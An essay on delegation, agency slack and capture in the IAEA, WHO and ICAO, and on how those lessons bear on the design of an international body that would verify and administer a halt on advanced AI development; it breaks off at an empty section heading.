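# Agency slack and capture in technical international organizations, and what they imply for a body overseeing an AI halt

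## How states delegate to technical agencies and how it goes wrong

An AI halt is an enforced stop to developing artificial intelligence systems beyond an agreed level of capability or training scale. If states agreed on a halt and gave an international agency, here called a halt body, the job of verifying and administering it, what would keep the agency doing that job? No halt body exists, but states have long experience of delegating technical work to permanent agencies, and a halt body would have to copy parts of what three of them do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates work against disease, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common rules for international flight.

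Critics of international agencies tend to contradict one another. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) opens with the protesters against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999, who saw the global economic institutions as runaway bureaucracies. Other critics saw the same institutions as tools that powerful Western countries used to impose their will, and a third group held that outsiders had hijacked agencies that once served their founders. Hawkins and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to wide differences in how much freedom agencies have. They also conclude that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design among states than within one. That is mildly encouraging for a body overseeing an AI halt, but such a body would be an unusually hard case because the members best able to evade its rules would also have the most to gain from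 doing so.

### Principals, agents, slack and capture

Delegation is a grant of authority from a principal to an agent that the principal can take back. When the owners of a block of flats hire a manager under an arrangement they can end, the owners are the principal and the manager is their agent. A principal must have both granted the authority and kept the power to revoke it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that alone does not make it the president's principal. Congress becomes one when it authorizes the president to design environmental regulations on its behalf and keeps the power to withdraw that authority. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), ICAO's founding treaty, allows the assembly of all member states to delegate powers to a smaller council and "revoke or modify" the delegation at any time.

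The principal is the state, or group of states acting together, that grants an international agency its authority and can withdraw it. The agent is the agency, especially its head (a director-general or secretary-general) and its permanent staff (the secretariat).

Discretion is the room for choice that the principal deliberately leaves to the agent. For example, the flat owners tell the manager to keep the roof sound and let her pick the roofer. The more precise the principal's rules, the less discretion the agent has, according to Büthe in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, a review of the book in which Hawkins and colleagues set out these definitions.

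Agency slack is independent action by the agent that the principal does not want, and it comes in two forms. Shirking is doing too little, as when the manager signs off the yearly fire inspection without inspecting the building. Slippage is pursuing one's own aims, as when she spends the repair fund on a marble lobby because she wants to run a grander building. Owners can reduce both by watching her more closely, but this takes time and money, which Hawkins and colleagues count as part of the loss from delegation. Delegation therefore always involves some loss, even with an honest agent, and states deciding whether to delegate have to weigh that loss against what they expect to gain.

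Capture means steering an agency away from its mandate and toward the interests of one powerful state or the industry it regulates. Capture by a state is like an apartment building manager fixing a leak for the penthouse owner, who pays a third of the bills, before repairing the fire doors. Capture by an industry is like the lift company writing the checklist that the manager uses to assess lifts.

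Outsiders can gain this kind of influence either by persuading the agent directly or by persuading the principals, who then instruct the agent accordingly. The second route involves no disobedience. If the lift company persuades the owners to order a lax checklist, the manager who applies it is following their instructions. Someone looking for disloyal staff would find none, even though the lifts were unsafe.

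### Why a guard against one danger invites the other

Principals try to limit slack by choosing the agent carefully, requiring reports, controlling the money, and dismissing the agent or declining to reappoint her. In an agency of unequal states, a powerful member can also use each of these tools to pressure the agent. Suppose the head of an inspectorate serves a short, renewable term. The rule is meant to deny a second term to a head who neglects the work, but a head who reports an awkward finding about a powerful member may also be denied one, and will know this while writing the report.

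Funding works the same way. An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state must legally pay, on an agreed scale. A voluntary contribution is money that a state or private donor chooses to give and can earmark, or restrict to a specific use. Budget leverage is the influence a payer gains by paying, withholding, earmarking or threatening to stop. Members can use it to cut off funds to a secretariat that is wasteful or one that is merely inconvenient to them, and a large enough payer can do this alone.

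Removing governments' means of pressuring an agency brings back the risk of agency slack. If the head serves one long term that nobody can cut short, and the budget arrives whatever the staff report, no government can easily threaten the agency or correct it. Staff who avoid difficult sites, or who go easy on firms that might later employ them, would be as protected as staff who tell the truth about a great power.

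The founders of all three agencies wrote both kinds of safeguard into the founding texts. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the Director General is "subject to the control of" the Board of Governors, which is a committee of states. The same article forbids the Director General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the agency, and every member promises not to try to influence them. The two rules are compatible on paper because states may direct the staff collectively, through a decision of the Board, but not individually. WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) contains nearly the same pair of rules. ICAO's version is narrower as written, since each state promises only not to influence its own nationals on the staff.

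An agency's formal independence is the protection from outside direction that its founding rules give it, while its independence in practice is the freedom from outside direction that it actually exercises. The two can differ widely. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues judge that the inspectors had little autonomy, the range of independent action that remains once all the controls are in place, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results.

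### One board or many masters

A collective principal is a group that gives its agent a single agreed instruction, as flat owners do when they vote at a meeting on what to tell their building manager. The manager has multiple principals if the owners, the mortgage bank and the city fire office each send her separate orders. International agencies usually face both situations at once.

A collective principal can issue an order only after enough of its members agree on it. ICAO's Council, for instance, adopts a technical standard by a two-thirds vote, currently 27 of 40 members, and the standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states, 97 of 193, register disapproval. No single government controls that many votes, so the voting rule gives some protection against capture by a state. It also makes it harder to correct staff who stray from what members want, because the members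 who object must first assemble a majority. A secretariat can therefore withstand opposition from half the members if it keeps the other half satisfied.

Voting rules also affect whether states delegate at all. Hawkins and colleagues expect delegation to be less likely when states' preferences diverge or when votes don't match the real distribution of power. The founders of a halt body would face both problems, because a few countries have most of the advanced AI industry and many have almost none. The IAEA's founders dealt with a similar imbalance by reserving Board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

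An agent with several principals can receive contradictory orders, and it may respond by playing the principals against each other or by serving the one that pays. WHO's regional directors are almost certain to face such orders. The Executive Board appoints each director in agreement with a committee of the region's governments. The regional office serves that committee under the general authority of the Director-General, and also carries out decisions of the Board and the full Assembly. Even a single government can make conflicting demands, if its health ministry wants WHO to be frank about an outbreak and its trade ministry would prefer silence. Donors can add further demands. A private foundation is strictly a third party, since it cannot revoke an agency's mandate, but an official whose salary depends on its grant may treat it as another principal.

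### Three agencies and their constitutions

The IAEA's Statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and came into force in July 1957. It charges the agency with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, so far as it is able, that its help serves no military purpose. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets yearly and gives each member one vote, but most of the power lies with the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects 22 more. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. Members fund administration and inspection through assessed contributions, and the Board may also accept voluntary ones. Safeguards are checks that nuclear material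 is not going to weapons. Where they apply, IAEA inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" that they need. The Statute applies safeguards only to the agency's own projects and to activities for which states request them, but most states have since accepted them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut off assistance and demand the return of materials, and the Conference can suspend the state's membership rights if the Board recommends it. The agency cannot force its way into a site, and a member may leave by giving written notice.

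Sixty-one states signed WHO's constitution in July 1946, and it came into force on 7 April 1948. Its stated objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples, is broad enough to cover almost any health activity. The World Health Assembly, in which each member has one vote, sets policy and approves the budget. An Executive Board carries out the Assembly's decisions. It has 34 people, each designated by a different member state for their technical competence in health. The Assembly appoints the Director-General from the Board's nomination. The Assembly divides the expenses among members on an agreed scale, and WHO may also accept gifts with conditions attached if the Assembly or the Board finds the conditions acceptable and consistent with the organization's objective. Unusually, the Assembly can adopt regulations, on matters such as quarantine and the safety of drugs in international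 trade, that bind every member that does not reject them or enter reservations within a set period. A treaty adopted by the Assembly binds only those who accept it. Members must report on their health laws and statistics, but the constitution provides no inspectors to check these reports, and WHO sends emergency aid only where a government requests or accepts it.

ICAO is the oldest of the three. Fifty-two states signed its founding convention in Chicago on 7 December 1944, and the organization was established on 4 April 1947, according to ICAO. Its aims include ensuring that civil aviation grows safely and in an orderly way, and promoting the industry's development. An Assembly of all members meets at least once every three years, approves the budget and apportions the costs. The Council governs between sessions. The Assembly elects the Council and must give adequate representation to the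 states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the main regions of the world. The Council appoints the Secretary General, who ICAO says is responsible to the Council as a whole. The current Secretary General is serving a second three-year term. The Council also adopts the technical standards, on the advice of an Air Navigation Commission whose members it appoints from states' nominees. A state that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

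Changing this structure is slow. In October 2016, states signed an amendment to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40, but it took effect only in June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th country to ratify it, according to ICAO. The Assembly filled the four new seats that November (Thome, 2026, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*). A halt body would be in difficulty if a change of this size to its founding treaty took nearly ten years, because AI changes so quickly.

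The apparent forced landing in Minsk of a Ryanair flight carrying an opposition journalist in May 2021 showed the limits of ICAO's authority. UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explained that the organization could not close Belarusian airspace or impose any other sanction. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* does provide for two penalties, but only if a government brings a formal dispute. If an airline then fails to comply with the final decision, every member must bar that airline from its airspace, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. Without such a case, the Council can call for an investigation or, according to ICAO's list of its functions, issue a condemnation.

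### The tasks of a halt body

Developers train an advanced AI model by adjusting it on very large amounts of data, using many thousands of specialized chips in data centres. Inspectors can look for the chips and buildings because they are physical objects. Published proposals differ on the details, but a halt body would have four main tasks.

The first task is to keep a register of the most powerful AI chips, recording who owns each one and where it is, from manufacture to disposal, much as IAEA inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Precise rules can govern most of this work, so staff would have little discretion. The likely failure is shirking. Staff would accept owners' declarations without checking them because checking is tedious, and the register would gradually become inaccurate.

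Inspecting data centres takes more judgment, because someone has to decide which sites to visit, how much warning to give, and how closely to examine what the chips are computing. The inspectors would see valuable trade secrets, and host governments would want a say in who came. The IAEA's Statute addresses both concerns by forbidding staff to disclose industrial secrets and requiring the agency to consult the state concerned before designating inspectors. Consultation is reasonable, but a government could use it to push for less thorough inspectors.

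A halt body would also have to decide which training remained permitted. A ban on all training would stop harmless work, so the staff or the board would need to set a threshold and keep lowering it as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. This task needs the most discretion, and much of the necessary expertise is in the regulated firms, so it is the task most open to industry capture. ICAO's founders saw a version of this problem and barred anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on the Council. But they also let a country depart from a standard by filing a notice of difference, which an airline network can tolerate but a halt might not survive if a major AI power did it.

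Reporting breaches comes last. At the IAEA, an inspector reports to the head of the agency, who passes the report to the board. The board then decides whether a breach has occurred and informs the members. Officials or governments could delay or soften the finding at each step. The board's membership matters most here. ICAO's convention bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, but the IAEA's Statute has no such bar for a Board member accused of a breach. If a halt body copied the Statute's rules on seats and voting, the states most advanced in AI would hold seats because of that lead and could vote on reports about themselves.

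## The case for keeping an agency under its members' control

Although the IAEA's rules let a powerful state vote on reports about itself, many scholars and governments worry more about an agency that its members can no longer correct. They argue first that a government joining an agency consents to lend it only limited authority, and answers to its own people for that decision. If the agency's staff then extend that authority on their own, voters cannot remove them, and a single government can do little except complain or leave.

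*Unintended Agency Problems* (Bradford, Gadinis and Linos, 2018) finds this pattern in the European Union. EU citizens may live and work in any member state, a right that fed British anger before the 2016 vote to leave. The European Court of Justice, rather than governments negotiating treaties, gave that right practical force. It relied on scant treaty language, often in cases that the European Commission brought against member states. The founders had made the court and the Commission independent so that no government could use them against another. Both bodies later used that independence to push integration further than some governments wanted. An agency that goes further than its members want may therefore lose them, and a halt on AI might not survive the departure of a leading AI power.

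The economist Roland Vaubel made the case using public choice, a branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. His *Principal-Agent Problems in International Organizations* (2006) treats voters as the ultimate principals. Their control over international officials weakens at every link in a long chain: voters elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, the government sends a delegate to a board, and the board supervises the head of the agency. Voters gain almost nothing from learning what a distant agency does, while its officials gain a good deal from a bigger budget and more staff. National politicians may not mind, since they can pass unpopular jobs to the agency and blame it afterwards.

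WHO's early history partly fits. As Cortell and Peterson recount in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, the budget rose sharply after 1960 on the Director-General's recommendation, over the loud objections of the main donors, until the Director-General agreed in 1967 to limit its growth. But the developing countries that wanted the money held two thirds of the votes, so the staff were doing what most members asked. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (2016), a review of the empirical literature, found that agencies' behaviour often reflects the interests of politicians as well as bureaucrats. That supports Vaubel's picture but weakens the case for the usual remedy, control by member governments, because on this view those governments are also agents that pursue their own interests.

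Hawkins and colleagues are calmer, since they do not think an international agency inherently harder to control than a domestic one.

### Five controls and what they cost

*The Logic of Delegation* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1991), a study of how the US Congress delegates, lists four ways to limit slack: contract terms, screening of agents, monitoring and reporting, and institutional checks. Writers on international agencies add sanctions to this list.

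Tight rules are the most direct form of control, but nobody can write them for events that nobody foresees. WHO's regulations on infectious disease long required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the staff had no legal authority to publish what they learned about other diseases from sources other than governments. In early 2003 SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from southern China. WHO officials publicly accused the Chinese government of keeping their staff out of the affected province and warned travellers away from Hong Kong, Toronto and other places. Cortell and Peterson class this as slippage, since the staff went well beyond their mandate. Yet rules strict enough to restrain the staff would also have delayed the warnings, and in May 2003 the World Health Assembly voted unanimously to let the Director-General use unofficial reports and issue alerts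 in future.

Screening means choosing staff for competence and checking them for bias. These aims conflict because professional training also shapes what people want. Cortell and Peterson attribute the WHO staff's boldness over SARS largely to their being doctors, who saw a duty to patients as well as to governments. Officials on loan from national ministries are less likely to share this kind of outlook, but they may stay loyal to their ministries. Screening would be especially difficult for a halt body, because many of the people able to judge a large training run have worked for the companies that conduct such runs, and many of the rest hold strong views about the danger.

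Reporting takes two forms, which political scientists call police patrols and fire alarms. In a patrol, the principal audits the agent at random. With an alarm, the principal waits for people affected by the agent to complain. Patrols cost more and need auditors who understand the work, while alarms only reveal problems that someone has a reason to report. An AI company would protest at once if an inspector shut down a lawful project but keep quiet if one skipped a building, so the members of a halt body would hear far more about excessive zeal than about shirking. In both forms, the agent can also shape the evidence, since its own staff write most of what the principals read.

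Checks and balances set one agent to watch another. In World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes, panels of three gave a first ruling, which the Appellate Body could overturn until it lost its quorum in 2019. Panel members disliked being overruled, partly because they feared losing later appointments, so they kept closer to the treaty. Checks and balances also cause delay and duplicate effort, and the agents may join forces instead of watching each other. Around 1990, six agencies, including WHO and the World Bank, ran competing AIDS programmes. When donor governments proposed merging the programmes in 1993, the six agencies united against the donors.

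Sanctions are the last means of control, and the usual one is a budget cut. In 1981 the Reagan administration thought that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was exceeding its role, most recently with an ambitious plan against pollution in the Caribbean. The United States paid about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, and the administration proposed to pay nothing but settled for a reduction. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, report that UNEP's staff stayed in the negotiations with less freedom, and that the 1983 convention lacked the specific targets they had wanted. The sanction worked, but a budget cut also leaves an agency less able to do the work its members want. Bradford and colleagues give the example of France, which could punish the European Commission over farm policy only by damaging a policy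 that France strongly supports.

Johnson and Urpelainen note that states able to punish an agency's misconduct afterwards have less need for tight rules beforehand. Such states may also rarely need to punish, because staff who expect a penalty avoid misconduct. An absence of sanctions is therefore hard to interpret, since the staff may be obedient or the members may be unable to agree on a penalty. Governments have strengthened their oversight of agencies. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt and colleagues, 2022) attributes this partly to governments' belief that some agencies had overstepped their mandates, but that belief doesn't show how often slack occurs.

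### How divided members lose control

These tools can fail even when all of them are in place, as a small example shows. Suppose a lenient state and a strict state share control of an agency that limits AI training. On a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a total ban), the lenient state wants 40, the strict state wants 60, and the agency's staff want 80. Each prefers the outcome closest to its own number. The staff set the limit, and the states can reverse it only if both agree.

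Any limit from 40 to 60 stays in place. If the staff choose 55, the lenient state wants to lower it and the strict state wants to raise it, so they never agree to change it. Both states want to lower any limit above 60. If the staff chose 70, the strict state would accept any replacement between 50 and 70, and the lenient state would bargain for the bottom of that range, so the staff could end up with less than 60. The staff therefore do best by choosing exactly 60, which the states leave in place.

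The staff's discretion is limited to the 20-point gap between what the two states want. If the states wanted 30 and 70, the gap would be 40 points and the staff would get 70. If both wanted 50, the staff would get 50, even though they preferred 80. Disagreement between principals therefore creates slack, but it doesn't affect them equally. At 60, the strict state gets what it wanted, while the lenient state is 20 points away from its preferred 40. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) likewise argues that, in real agencies, different states can bear very different "sovereignty costs" when they delegate to the same body.

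Similarly, the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, lent more extensively when its five most powerful members were most divided. Mark Copelovitch found this in research that Bradford and colleagues cite. The WTO's rules made it even harder for members to overrule the Appellate Body, whose rulings stood unless every member voted to reject them, including the member that had just won. In a dispute over bananas, the Appellate Body decided that private lawyers could represent governments, which had never happened in fifty years of trade disputes. The United States disagreed, but St Lucia, which wanted to use such lawyers, would never have voted to reject the decision.

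If the states move first, with the limit at 50, the staff may only propose changes and each state can veto any of them. The lenient state blocks every increase and the strict state blocks every reduction, so the veto removes the agency's slack but also leaves it unable to change the limit.

Paralysis would let the limit weaken, because a fixed cap on computation becomes less strict in effect as training methods improve. Suppose that its effective strictness slips from 50 to 45. The strict state wants to restore it, but the lenient state prefers 45 and refuses. The two will not agree to tighten the limit until it falls below 40, and even then the lenient state will accept only a small correction. The example is close to a current proposal, because a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that argues for a halt, provides for a council of two states.

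A majority vote avoids both slack and deadlock if there are enough members. Suppose a third state wants 50, and any two of the three can set the limit. If the staff choose 60, the states that want 40 and 50 can lower it. If the staff choose 45, the states that want 50 and 60 can raise it. The limit settles at 50. But a state with a great deal to lose will hesitate to join a body in which two others can outvote it.

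Bradford and colleagues argue that founding governments weaken their own later control over an agency. Because they mostly fear each other when they set it up, each demands a veto, posts for its own nationals and a place on the agenda for its favourite issues. Years later, the vetoes make it almost impossible to assemble the votes to correct the staff. By then the nationals have become loyal to the organization, and the long agenda lets the staff choose their own priorities.

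The oil crisis of 1973 showed how a unanimity rule can paralyze an organization. Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the Netherlands and the United States, and the Netherlands asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial countries, to release oil from a stockpile that the organization administered. Every member had to approve the release, and France and Britain withheld their approval. The members then considered abolishing the unanimity rule, but that also required unanimity. They got around the rule by founding a new body, the International Energy Agency.

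### Officials who help design the next agency

The OECD's own staff helped to design the new agency. They secured for their Secretary-General the right to nominate its head.

Officials from existing international organizations often help design new ones. Johnson and Urpelainen found such involvement in about 65 per cent of a random sample of 180 organizations. In about 80 cases, however, they recorded only support services, such as running the meetings. They found real influence over the design in about 35, but they counted unclear cases as support, so the true number may be higher. The organizations that states created alone tended to be forums for discussion, which need little expertise.

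Johnson and Urpelainen argue that states can end up giving more freedom, rather than less, to officials who openly disagree with them if those officials prefer the status quo, would lose from changing it, and have information that states need. States must then offer the officials influence in return for their effort.

Their main case is the dispute over AIDS programmes. Donor governments threatened to cut off AIDS money to six agencies unless they combined their programmes. The threat was empty because the agencies had the medical knowledge and the contacts in each country, and a new body could not work without them. So the donors let the six agencies design it. On the board of the resulting organization, UNAIDS, states rotate through 22 seats, civil society groups have five, and the sponsoring agencies hold permanent seats. A Dutch official complained that the agencies' employees had proved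 "too powerful".

Officials would not necessarily also design a halt body. Johnson (2014) finds that states tend to monopolize the negotiations when an organization directly affects their security or survival, as an AI halt plainly would. But states would still depend on technical experts, some of whom work at the regulated companies, and could strike the same bargain with those experts that the donors struck with the six agencies.

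### Why the fear is stronger for a halt body

WHO's travel warnings kept some tourists away from Toronto. A mistaken order from a halt body could stop a company's main project, or close a line of research in every member country at once. No rival laboratory could carry on the work and show that the order was wrong. The losses would also fall mostly on the few countries that have much advanced AI development to stop, as they do on the lenient state in the example.

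Secrecy would make the staff harder to check. Inspectors would learn how the leading models work and where the largest clusters of chips are, and publishing the details would help someone break the halt. Members would therefore often have to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence. Staff who wanted a stricter limit could present the alarming findings and leave out the reassuring ones, and a government with no advanced laboratories of its own would be unable to tell.

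The most distinctive worry is that the body would have a stake in its own permanence. Unlike an agency that fights disease, which will always have work to do, it would lose its purpose once governments agreed that AI development could safely resume. Governments would presumably ask its staff whether that time had come. The staff's salaries and reputations would depend on the answer, which would put pressure on even honest and public-spirited people to prolong the halt. They would be blamed if they approved an end to it and a disaster followed, but if they kept it going for ten needless years, nobody would see the medicines and inventions that went undeveloped.

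It is uncertain how strong the pull would be. The six agencies' resistance to a merger shows that officials will fight for a programme, but concern for survival can make them cautious. Cortell and Peterson describe WHO officials who opposed new political tasks because a quarrel among members might destroy the organization. The staff of a halt body might similarly decide that stubbornness would lead the major powers to leave.

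Members could deal with the problem by giving the halt an expiry date. Here too, the effect depends on who has to agree. If the halt continues until both states in the example vote to end it, staff who want to keep it need to persuade only one of them. If it lapses unless both vote to renew it, staff have to persuade both, but either state can end the halt alone, perhaps just when its own companies are ready to race ahead.

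### When "the members" means the strongest member

Critics of member control object that it often amounts to control by one state. The UNEP case gives them good evidence. In early 1981, 23 of 27 Caribbean states had formally adopted the action plan that UNEP's staff drafted. The United States then threatened the budget, and the binding convention that followed was weaker than the staff had proposed. To the US government, this was a principal restraining an overactive agent, but a small island state with sewage on its beaches might have called it capture.

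Defenders of member control reply that collective control is the best protection weak states have because, as Tierney stresses, a single member normally cannot instruct, hire or dismiss the agent. Insulating the staff from all governments would leave a great power just as able to threaten them and would take away the vote that lets the other members object.

Tierney's evidence comes from the months before the Iraq war. In late 2002 the United States wanted the UN Security Council to authorize force, which required nine of fifteen votes and no veto. To persuade doubtful members, it needed the UN and IAEA weapons inspectors to report that Iraq was in serious breach of earlier resolutions. American officials repeatedly tried to influence the inspectors' conduct and wording, but according to Tierney they could do very little. Some of these officials decided that the inspectors were biased or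 incompetent. In Tierney's view, the inspectors were loyal agents of the Council as a whole, which had given them their orders.

This is hard to reconcile with the view of Hawkins, Tierney and their colleagues that constant pressure had left the inspectors with little autonomy. But constant pressure can fail, and here the formal rules seem to have held against the strongest member even when it cared intensely. They did not prevent the war, which the United States began in March 2003 without the Council's authorization.

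The reply is weaker on funding. The United States could not dismiss an inspector without the agreement of the rest of the Security Council, but it could cut its payments to UNEP without anyone else's vote. Tierney accepts that theories built on formal rules will be misleading if staff respond mainly to bribes or outside interests. A dominant donor can also make these theories misleading. Collective control would therefore protect a halt body from its strongest member only if that member could not withdraw the money on its own.

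## The case for insulating an agency from states and industry

When one government can cut an agency's budget on its own, everyone else has reason to doubt that the agency's conclusions are its own. People who consider capture a greater danger than slack start from that doubt. They think staff who drift a little from their members' wishes can still do useful work, and Ranjit Lall's statistical comparisons of agencies give this some support. A captured agency, in their view, lends a respected name to decisions that its mandate forbids. They also reject the assumption that governments delegate only to have their wishes carried out, because governments sometimes delegate when they do not trust what they themselves will want later.

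### Delegating in order to be bound

In *Two Logics of Delegation*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (2001) separated two reasons for delegating a decision. The first is efficiency, where a busy principal saves time and effort by choosing an agent who will do what the principal would have done. The second is credibility, where a government wants others to believe a promise that it will later be tempted to break. An agent who must follow the politician's directions "could not possibly enhance the commitment".

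Public utilities illustrate the second reason. A water company lays pipes that it cannot move or sell elsewhere. The city promises a fair price before the company builds, but once the pipes are in the ground, the next city council can win votes by forcing the price below cost. A company that foresees this will build too little or nothing, leaving residents without the water they need. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) cites economic historians who think the purpose was to keep cities from breaking such promises.

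Governments have the same difficulty with one another. If several countries agree to fine industrial polluters and each enforces the fines at home, every national regulator will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms. Because enforcement always takes some judgment, the other governments cannot tell whether a small fine reflects favouritism or an honest view of the case. Majone thinks this is why European governments gave the European Commission more power over pollution than a single market strictly needed. An AI halt would create a stronger temptation. Each government would want the others' laboratories to stop, but would find reasons why its own best project fell just below the threshold. A halt would also have to survive elections, since no government can bind its successor.

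The Commission was an imperfect solution. Many commissioners are politicians who expect to resume their careers at home, so they find it hard to resist pressure from their own governments. Majone (2000) also saw the European Parliament's growing influence over the Commission as a threat to its credibility, and proposed giving more powers to independent agencies that would work within networks of national regulators.

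Majone's theory implies that governments should place fewer constraints on an agency when they delegate for credibility, because the purpose is to limit their own control. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that governments generally attached more statutory constraints when the motive was credibility than when it was efficiency. This counts against the theory but does not refute it, because a limit that governments write into law beforehand narrows what the agency may do without letting any of them steer a particular decision later.

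### Trustees

Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, calls a body that governments create for its credibility a trustee. For example, a father might put money in trust for his daughter and ask a solicitor known for honesty to manage it. If he later runs into debt, he cannot simply tell the solicitor to return the money. Under Alter's definition, the principal chooses the trustee for its personal or professional reputation, lets it decide by its own best judgment or professional standards, and asks it to act for a beneficiary other than the principal. The principal can still revoke the trustee's authority, so a trustee is also an agent as Hawkins and colleagues define the term. Alter places pure agents and trustees at opposite ends of a scale, and an agency can move along it as it earns its own reputation.

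What counts as misconduct depends on whether there is a beneficiary. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the trustee's powers and served the purpose for which the principal granted them. WHO's warnings about SARS look like slippage if its staff were agents of the member governments, but they were part of the job if the staff were trustees for people who might catch the disease.

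Threats also work less well on trustees, in Alter's account. A government that wants to punish a trustee must usually persuade other governments that it overstepped its powers. Trustees with strong professional standards may accept a penalty rather than be seen to betray them. And if the public thinks the decision was right, the threat looks like interference. Unhappy governments therefore tend to argue with a trustee, attack its reputation, or avoid referring matters to it.

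Her evidence comes from international courts. Alter's earlier study, *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*, reviewed the usual means of control and found most of them weak. Judges do often side with the country that nominated them, but one vote rarely settles a case. Erik Voeten, whose research she cites, studied 5,010 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and found only 31 in which a country won by one vote with its own judge in the majority. In 11 of these, the judge's tactical voting had probably saved the country from an adverse ruling. Governments rarely overturn judgments, either. Another scholar found only four occasions when EU governments had passed legislation to counteract a ruling by the European Court of Justice.

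Governments can still hurt a court without changing its rulings. After the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in a case that Nicaragua had brought, the United States withdrew from the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, challenge the trustee view and treat appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body as a way for governments to influence its judges. The United States later went further. It could not dictate the body's judgments, but the rules let a single member block new appointments, and it did so, leaving the body without a quorum.

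A halt body would also resemble a prosecutor's office, which Alter treats as an exception, more than a court. Cutting a court's budget mostly delays translations and paperwork, because the parties pay their own lawyers and gather their own evidence. A prosecutor has to pay for the investigation, and one chief prosecutor decides which cases to pursue. Governments that control the money or the appointment can therefore influence which crimes reach the judges. Inspectors looking for hidden data centres would depend on their budget in the same way, so the good record of judges is only weak evidence that inspectors could resist government pressure.

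It also matters whom the delegation binds. Alter (2008) distinguishes delegations by which governments bind themselves from delegations by which they bind others. Those that bind others are more common and require a government to give up less sovereignty. For a country with no advanced AI laboratories, a halt would mostly bind others. But the United States and China, whose consent matters most, would be binding themselves, so they would have to make the rarer kind of commitment and give up more sovereignty.

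### Why a verifier must be believed

Powerful states might still agree to insulate an agency, because a neutral agency can do things for them that they cannot do themselves. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, attribute the usefulness of such organizations to centralization (a permanent structure and staff) and independence (authority to act with some autonomy, and often neutrally, in a defined field). A poor country may accept economic conditions from an international lender that it could never be seen to accept from its former colonial ruler. A great power also gains if it favours those conditions, but if it interferes too openly, the borrower will treat the lender as that power's instrument. Abbott and Snidal accept that independence is never complete, because members can always restructure an organization or ignore it.

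The same reasoning applies to information. *Trust but Verify* (Abbott 1993) describes rules for producing information as an important class of treaty provisions that many earlier analysts had neglected. If the United States announced that a Chinese data centre had broken an AI halt, or China said the same of an American one, other governments would discount the accusation. They would trust an agency's report more only if they believed the agency would have reported differently had the facts been different.

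A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this belief matters. Suppose one suspected site in five is breaking the rules, and inspectors raise an alarm at 90% of those sites and, by mistake, at 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 suspected sites, 200 are in breach and 800 are not. The inspectors raise 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 180 of the 220 alarms are right. An alarm therefore raises an observer's estimate of the chance of a breach from 20% to about 82%.

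Now suppose observers think there is an even chance that a powerful sponsor ordered the alarm regardless of the facts. In 500 of the 1,000 cases, an alarm is certain, so there are 100 correct alarms and 400 false ones. In the other 500, the inspectors work honestly and raise 90 correct alarms and 20 false ones. In total, 190 of the 610 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises observers' belief in a breach to only about 31%.

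Better equipment would hardly help. If honest inspectors never missed a breach and never made a mistake, belief would still rise only to 33%, because nearly all of the doubt comes from the suspected order. Milder suspicion also does a lot of damage. If *q* is the probability that the sponsor ordered the alarm, the observer's belief after hearing it, with the original detection and error rates, is

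(0.18 + 0.02*q*) / (0.22 + 0.78*q*).

If an observer's suspicion of the agency is 10%, their belief after an alarm that a breach has occurred falls from 82% to 61%. At about 19%, they think a breach is only as likely as not. A government that would risk a confrontation only if a breach were more likely than not would then have no reason to act.

Most of a halt body's reports would presumably be reassuring, and suspicion makes these less credible too. When honest inspectors raise no alarm, the chance of a breach falls to about 3%. If observers think there is an even chance that a powerful state ordered the inspectors to keep quiet, the chance of a breach falls only to about 12%. A government that cannot rely on clean reports about a rival has a reason to restart its own programme in secret.

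These results depend on what observers believe, so an honest agency whose rules make it look compromised would lose as much credibility as a dishonest one. They also depend on whom the agency accuses. An alarm about the sponsor's close ally would be more convincing, since the sponsor is unlikely to have ordered it. But observers who thought zealous staff had raised an alarm to prolong the halt would doubt it as much as if they thought the sponsor had ordered it. Insulating inspectors from governments therefore makes their reports more credible only if people trust the inspectors more than they trust the governments.

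### How industries capture their regulators

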